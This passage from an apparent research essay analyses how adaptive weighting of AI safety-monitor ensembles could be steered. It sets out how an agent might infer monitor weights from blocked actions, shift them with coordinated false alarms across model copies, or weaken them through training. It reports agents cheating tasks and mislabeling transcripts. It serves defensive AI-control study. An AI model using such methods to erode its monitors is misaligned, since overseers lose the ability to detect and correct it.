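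The platform's guarantee held throughout. Suppose it promises that at most 2% of recommendations will be unwanted, and 1% of users flag everything. By the paper's formula, everyone else then gets at most 1% unwanted videos, because the coordinated users account for half of the 2%. The system achieves this by filtering more heavily and filling the gaps with videos people have already watched. A weighting rule could similarly stay within its regret bound while the ensemble became less useful. However, the group couldn't reduce the exposure of one chosen category of videos.

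A developer can make the first premise false by measuring a monitor's misses on planted test cases and its false alarms on an archive of activity from before the current agent. Using planted cases for only part of the recall score also helps. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of both planted and real cases, and planted cases count for 80% of its score. An agent that cut the monitor's recall on real cases to 50% would lower the score only to 82%. But the archive goes out of date, so a monitor that raises too many false alarms on a new kind of work would keep its weight until someone updated the archive.

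### Finding out which monitors matter

An agent can learn about the weights from which of its actions are blocked. Four actions, each blocked or passed, have 16 possible combinations of outcomes, so in principle they can single out one of ten monitors. The agent would have to know what each monitor flags, which it usually wouldn't, but rough knowledge may be enough. In De Toni and colleagues' simulation, about eight users who flagged a tenth of their videos lowered recommendation quality by roughly 10% if they knew the internal risk scores, and by 2% if they had to guess from public "like" counts.

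Game theory supports both sides. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) proves that an optimizer that doesn't know the learner's payoffs can't be sure of earning even its Stackelberg value, because for any method it uses, some low-regret learner will keep it below that value. But in two examples, partial knowledge of the learner's update rule lets the optimizer work out the payoffs and succeed. Exponential weights is a textbook algorithm, so a developer should assume that a capable agent knows how it works, though not necessarily what loss the developer assigns to a miss.

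Keeping the weights secret is therefore a weak defense, and it can backfire. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study applicants who can't see the current classifier and respond to a weighted average of past ones, where each step back in time multiplies a classifier's weight by γ. In the worst case, the learner makes about 1/(1 − γ) times as many mistakes as it would if it revealed the classifier, or ten times as many for γ = 0.9, ignoring constants. This is partly because applicants keep responding to rules the learner has already corrected. The result covers deterministic learners and a new applicant each round, so it is only a warning for one persistent agent.

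A more reliable rule is to separate blocking from reweighting. A fixed set of monitors does the blocking during a session, and the adjustable weights affect only which sessions people read afterwards. What the agent sees during a session then doesn't depend on the current weights. Information about the weights could still reach it later, for example through a reviewer's comment in a project file, so the developer would have to keep review results out of the agent's reach.

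### Acting alike across sessions

Copies of one model share the same tendencies, so their effects can add up without any memory or communication. At the learning rate of 0.043 used earlier, if one of two equally weighted monitors makes 51 more errors than the other, its weight falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Suppose that in 1% of sessions an agent does something acceptable that only the stricter monitor flags. That monitor would then raise 51 extra false alarms in about 5,100 sessions. OpenAI's coding agents would complete that many sessions in less than two hours at the rate estimated earlier, although reviewers would need longer to label the cases. If each monitor otherwise raises false alarms in 1% of sessions, their totals would typically differ by only about ten by chance.

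Steering in the full sense also requires the agent to act for a later advantage, and the evidence for such persistent goals in deployed models is weak. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* found no long-term power-seeking goals in production or training at any participating company. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic was "fairly confident" that when earlier versions of that model misbehaved severely, they were trying to complete users' tasks by unwanted means and weren't pursuing hidden goals. Work from Anthropic's 2025 fellowship program on models from several developers, described by The Biggish in *Anthropic research*, found that as tasks got harder and reasoning got longer, failures looked more like unpredictable errors than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Such errors would mostly cancel out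 in a monitor's record.

Some evidence points the other way. According to METR's report, one agent considered how human reviewers would react while it widened a confidence interval to make a cheated solution look plausible. Anthropic has published simulated case studies in which frontier models mislabeled transcripts to influence what happened next. An agent that did this while labeling cases for a weighting rule could change the weights directly, so no model should label the cases used to score its own monitors.

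Later in 2026, in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing the incidents in its security tests. Anthropic identified two recurring alignment problems in those incidents, one of which was biased reasoning. It has also given METR wide-ranging access for an independent investigation.

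This evidence supports recurring tendencies more than persistent plans. But METR acknowledged predictable gaps in the monitoring and possible overfitting in its detection methods, and an agent with long-term goals would be the hardest kind to detect. That nobody observed such goals therefore makes the third premise less likely but doesn't come close to ruling it out.

The third premise is also difficult to make false with a protocol (the rules for which actions to block or review). A developer can delete notes between sessions, and one of Anthropic's risk reports includes constraints on the spread of complex plans. Neither measure removes tendencies that every copy of the model shares. The developer can instead make consistency less useful by limiting how much of the scoring data can come from any one model.

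De Toni and colleagues' remedy, calibrating the filter separately for each user, would be counterproductive here. It protects other people because coordinated users can affect only their own recommendations. But a monitored agent would want to change its own monitoring, and separate weights for each agent would give it sole control of the record used to weight its monitors. Pooling data from several agents is safer, as long as they don't all run on the same model.

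### Whether people would notice in time

A monitored agent could steer which monitors survive too quickly or too gradually for human overseers to catch. Quick steering could work because labels for false alarms usually arrive long before labels for misses. Gradual steering would resemble the case of the network detector, where each week's change was small enough to look like ordinary growth.

People could intervene too late even when they supply the labels. In the example above, reviewers would have to clear 51 false alarms before the stricter monitor's weight fell to 0.1, but each reviewer would see only a few cases, correctly judge them acceptable and move on. Only someone watching the weights would see the trend. For now, staff may be deciding for themselves which monitors to keep, though possibly from the same misleading record.

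To keep people in control, the limit on weight changes should apply to the total change since a person last approved the weights, not just to each update. If the weighting rule may lower a weight by at most 5% a week, a monitor that starts at 0.5 can still fall to 0.035 within a year. With a 20% limit on the total change, the same monitor could fall only to 0.4 until someone examined the reasons.

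The developer can also test every update before adopting it. Nelson and colleagues tested a spam filter's updates by measuring how training on each message would change its performance on a small set of known mail. In preliminary tests, the method rejected all the messages designed to do broad damage and none of the ordinary spam. It failed against messages designed to block one particular future email, because the test set contained nothing like that email. A trial on planted cases would likewise reveal a general loss of recall, but could miss the loss of the only monitor that recognizes a rare kind of sabotage.

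### What steering would gain and risk

Manipulating a system that rewards past behavior can be cheap. On the social network X, Community Notes are short corrections that appear under a post once people who usually disagree both rate them helpful. The system infers each rater's viewpoint from their earlier ratings, so an account's history determines how much its next rating counts. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) simulated accounts that built up suitable histories before acting together. Fewer than ten ratings were enough to get up to 10.7% of the notes with below-median scores displayed. The estimated cost was about $30.50 for one note, nearly all of it for maintaining ten accounts.

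Their simulation covered only the core scoring method, and X has other safeguards. A new one, already deployed, recomputes each note's score using only ratings that the platform requested and holds the note back if the two scores differ too much. If the platform asked a random 1% of users, an attacker would need 100 times as many accounts, raising the cost to about $3,000.

Random audits of an AI agent wouldn't make steering harder in the way that random sampling does on X. Sampling works there because the manipulators are a small part of the population, so most draws miss them. When one agent produces nearly all the activity, nearly every draw selects that agent. Audits still correct the bias from reviewing only flagged cases, and they might reveal the misbehavior that steering was meant to protect.

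The risk of exposure depends on how recognizable the steering is. If each of the 51 false alarms had an independent 1% chance of making a reviewer suspicious, the chance of at least one raising suspicion would be 40%. At 5% each, it would be 93%. Both rates may be too high, because each action is acceptable on its own and only the pattern is suspicious. An agent would also have to value a distant benefit enough to risk discovery, which could lead to retraining or loss of access. The evidence on whether agents have such persistent goals is uncertain.

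A developer has more control over what the agent would gain by weakening a monitor than over the agent's attitude to risk. For a short list of dangerous actions, such as changing access permissions, a flag from any active monitor could trigger a block, whatever the monitor's weight. The agent would then gain nothing on those actions by lowering a monitor's weight, though it would still gain by getting the monitor retired. The list has to be short because, with ten monitors that each raise false alarms on 1% of acceptable activity, this rule would block up to 10% of the acceptable actions on it.

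### The same outcome without a plan

Training can weaken the monitors' record in the same way even if the agent has no goals. Monitors H and L from earlier have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the threshold is 0.5, so the ensemble flags a shortcut only when H does. Suppose an agent in training at first takes 100 harmful shortcuts per round, 50 of a kind that only H flags and 50 of a kind that only L flags. Training penalizes whatever the ensemble flags, and each round halves the number of shortcuts of that kind.

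| | Before training | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts that only H flags | 50 | 1.6 |
| Shortcuts that only L flags | 50 | 50 |
| Share of shortcuts that the ensemble flags | 50% | 3% |
| H's true recall | 50% | 3% |

The training removed nearly half the harm. It also made H look useless, since H still raises false alarms but now catches almost nothing. A weighting rule would reduce H's weight, and even a retirement test based on a complete record of shortcuts would correctly measure H's recall as low. Once H had lost its influence, training would no longer penalize the first kind of shortcut, which could return if it helped the agent finish tasks. This could happen even if the agent didn't know that monitors exist.

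Choosing among finished models can have a similar effect. Suppose a developer has ten candidates. Two never misbehave, five misbehave in ways the monitors flag, and three misbehave in ways the monitors miss. If the developer picks at random from the five unflagged candidates, the chance of choosing a model with hidden misbehavior is 60%, compared with 30% for a random pick from all ten.

There is some evidence that the conditions exist for a monitored agent to decide which monitors survive. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, lists issues in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, including that the company exposed its models' written reasoning to grading pressure. If training rewards or penalizes the reasoning itself, a monitor that relies on it may lose accuracy. Examples from network routing and recommender systems also involve no adversary. *ANTIDOTE* cites earlier evidence that ordinary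 routing outages can distort the same network detector, and De Toni and colleagues warn that a few people who often click "Not Interested" in good faith could affect a recommender much as a coordinated group would.

Unintended selection needs only the first and fourth premises and training that responds to the monitors, so it is more likely than deliberate steering. Evidence that models lack hidden goals doesn't make it less likely. A developer can interrupt it by freezing the ensemble weights during training and keeping at least one monitor out of both training and model selection. Because nothing has selected against that monitor's flags, a large gap between its results and the ensemble's would be a warning. Measuring H's recall on the archive would also help, because it would still be 50%.

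### Which updates can be automatic

Some protocols block an action until it is cleared, and others let it proceed and review it later. The reweighting algorithm should be more tightly restricted in a blocking protocol, because if it wrongly lowers a monitor's weight, harmful actions take effect at once. In a review protocol, the developer can still read the sessions that the old weights would have selected, although the harm may already have happened.

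| Change | Who decides | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering the review queue | Algorithm | Every flagged session still gets a review |
| Sending more sessions to review | Algorithm, up to a daily limit | Extra review adds scrutiny, but reviewers have limited time |
| Returning to the last approved weights | Algorithm | A person has already examined them |
| Changing weights within the total limit | Algorithm, for review only | The limit stops small changes from adding up |
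| Changing weights beyond the limit | Person | A long trend may come from the agent or its training |
| Changing which monitors can block | Person | The effect is immediate, and the agent can observe it |
| Retiring a monitor | Person | The ensemble permanently loses its flags |
| Changing the learning rate or the loss for a miss | Person | Either can change which monitors win |

Changes that increase scrutiny can still be unsafe to leave to an algorithm, because raising one monitor's weight lowers the others'. Heavier filtering can also do harm, as it did with the spam filter and the video recommendations. If false alarms overwhelm the reviewers, they may read each case less carefully, or staff may switch the monitor off. The daily limit keeps the algorithm from overwhelming the reviewers, and reaching it should alert a person.

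When the algorithm detects signs of manipulation, it should restore the last approved weights instead of freezing the current ones. Otherwise, an agent that had already shifted the weights in its favor could preserve the shift by triggering the freeze.

Human approval adds little if the approver sees only the record that the weighting rule used. After the training described above, that record would show that H raised many false alarms and caught almost nothing, so a careful person would probably retire it. The approver also needs H's results on planted cases and on the archive, and a count of the cases that only H caught. Someone who hasn't worked on the agent's training might be a better judge, since the team training the agent benefits from fewer flags. Deletion should wait longer than retirement because it can't be undone.

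### Why a safety case can't reuse old error rates

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If it relies on monitoring, it will often include the ensemble's miss rate. That rate applies to one particular set of monitors, weights and thresholds. For example, the two independent monitors described earlier, each with a recall of 70%, together miss 9% of misbehavior. If reweighting lowers one monitor's weight so far that its flag no longer counts, the ensemble misses 30%, even though neither monitor has changed.

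The agent may also behave differently under the new weights, as in the earlier server example, and rerunning the new ensemble on old transcripts wouldn't show that change.

Performance on clean data can also be a poor guide to performance under manipulation. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) tested 11 detectors on data from a water treatment system after contaminating 1% to 10% of their training data in three ways. Some detectors remained fairly stable while others did not, and their results on clean data alone didn't predict which. The more stable ones included principal component analysis, the method behind the network detector that failed in 2008. The difference from the 2008 result may come from the data or the type of contamination, so a developer can't assume that a method robust in one setting will be robust in another.

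Choosing monitors by their scores also makes the chosen monitors' scores too optimistic. Suppose ten monitors all have a true recall of 80%, and the developer tests each on a separate set of 50 cases. The best result will average about 88%, by luck. A developer who quoted this figure for the surviving monitor in a safety case would be claiming a miss rate of 12% when the real one was 20%. To estimate the survivor's recall, the developer needs cases that were not used in the selection.

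One solution is to freeze the ensemble, measure it on fresh cases and measure it again after every change. Another is to calculate the worst error rate that the permitted weights could produce. For example, an ensemble might combine three yes-or-no monitors that have recalls of 90%, 70% and 50% and miss cases independently. With a threshold of 0.5, the weights can produce only four decision rules, apart from exact ties.

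| Weights | When the ensemble flags | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| A has more than half | A flags | 90% |
| B has more than half | B flags | 70% |
| C has more than half | C flags | 50% |
| Nobody has half | At least two monitors flag | 80% |

If the algorithm may choose any weights, the developer can claim a recall of only 50% in the safety case. If no monitor may reach half the total weight, the developer can claim 80%, but then changing the weights never changes a decision. Adding monitors creates more possible rules, and the developer can permit a few of them after testing each one.
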